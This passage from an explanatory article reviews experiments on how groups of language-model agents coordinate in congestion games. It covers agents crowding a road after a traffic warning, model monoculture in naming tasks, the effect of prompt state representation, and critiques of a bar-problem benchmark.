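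People seem to have learned this from their own trips. In the groups with 15 agents, 62 percent of people took the named road in rounds 2 to 5, and 95 percent took it in the last ten rounds. Across the mixed groups, people switched roads after 73 percent of slow days and 22 percent of fast ones. They had little idea how many agents they were playing with. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63 to 69 percent of the group, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

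In all eight sets of three groups, traffic became more uneven as the share of agents rose. However, the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first, so the number of agents partly depended on when people arrived. This weakens the causal evidence somewhat, although it could hardly explain a 37-minute gap between people and agents in the same group.

### Do similar rules explain the crowding?

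Ezaki and colleagues attribute the crowding to agents applying similar decision rules to the same message. Agents built on the same model respond to the forecast in the same way, so they all avoid the same road. Individual tendencies varied little under the warning, which fits this explanation.

Similar agents crowd a road when they share a strong preference for it, and the warning created one among the GPT-5.4-mini agents. Similarity alone does not cause crowding, since the same agents did fairly well when they received only the tip, and identical agents that flipped fair coins would do even better. The agents without a broadcast lost just as much time, so a shared message isn't necessary for crowding. Their similar experiences could have created a shared preference instead.

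The researchers did not mix different models on the same roads, which would be the most direct test. Evidence from a simpler game suggests that mixing might help. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things like a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching a partner's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

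| Goal | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models adjusted in the right direction, but models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. In the last task, the models mostly wrote in their reasoning about picking something obscure, so they appear to have understood the goal, but copies still often settled on the same obscure answer. Asking models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random lowered agreement between copies to 12 percent. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

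Mixing models would help less with two roads if the models all favor the same road. After the warning, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning took the named road 4 percent of the time, and Claude and Gemini each took it 13 percent of the time. If an equal mixture of the three kept these rates, about 10 percent of the agents would take the named road, and the average trip would still be about 86 minutes. Human groups stayed balanced because people who took the named road offset those who avoided it, but none of these models tended to take it after the warning.

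The prompt may also have contributed to the crowding. It asked every agent to think about how others would react, whereas the instructions for people did not. People could earn a bonus of up to £2 for shorter trips, while the agents had only the prompt, and the researchers ran the human and all-agent groups at different times. The differences between people and agents therefore reflect more than how they think. Removing the request to anticipate others from the agents' prompt would show how much of the avoidance depends on it.

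The study also did not test the effect of publicity on its own. In the main runs, all agents received the same broadcast. In other runs, only some agents received the warning, but the prompt still stated that the other drivers had similar information, so a warned agent had no reason to think it was in a minority.

### What agents see of one another

How a prompt presents past traffic also affects agents' choices. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose between two identical routes for 40 rounds. When the prompt contained a full transcript of the game so far, an average of only about 15 percent of agents took the less crowded route each round. With a compact summary, about 40 percent did, close to the equilibrium of 50 percent.

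Agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own past choices instead of everyone's. This appears to conflict with the two-road results, where agents that saw only their own history changed roads almost every day. The experiments used different models and prompts, so neither establishes a general rule about hiding other agents' choices.

Goodyear and colleagues then added a link that created a third route, as in the Braess paradox. In equilibrium all 18 agents take this route, and each trip costs 360, up from 300 without it. An average of 17.7 agents took it when they saw a summary of their own choices and how much more they could have earned, compared with 4.7 when they saw a full transcript of everyone's choices and their own earnings. The average was 14.8 in an earlier experiment with people. In this game, prompts that brought agents closer to equilibrium generally lowered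 their earnings.

No replication of the two-road experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the newest related work, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play six games, and varied how many of the other agents' past choices each agent could see. Seeing more helped or made no difference in the two coordination games. In the one congestion game, where agents decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full, seeing more tended to make the group worse off.

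These results agree with the theory's contrast between the two kinds of game, but they come from one model and one congestion game. Seeing more also hurt in two games about contributing to a common fund. Ilami and Heydari therefore explain the pattern by whether the choices that attract individuals harm the group, rather than by whether actions are complements or substitutes.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Smaller models overloaded the supply in 53.8 percent of rounds and larger ones in 72.5 percent. Mori and Johnson compared these rates with those expected from agents that request a unit at random, with a probability equal to the supply divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload the supply in 25.9 percent of rounds with three agents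 and one unit, and in 31.25 percent with four agents and two units. They attribute the models' higher rates to agents reasoning alike about a shared history.

But the benchmark does not account for the agents' incentives. Agents scored a point for requesting a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, and for holding back when there wasn't. With those payoffs, agents who randomised independently at equilibrium rates would cause overloads 50 percent of the time in the first case and about 57 percent in the second. Similar reasoning is therefore not needed to explain the smaller models' record. It might be needed to explain the larger models' record, but some other settings also differed between the small and large models.
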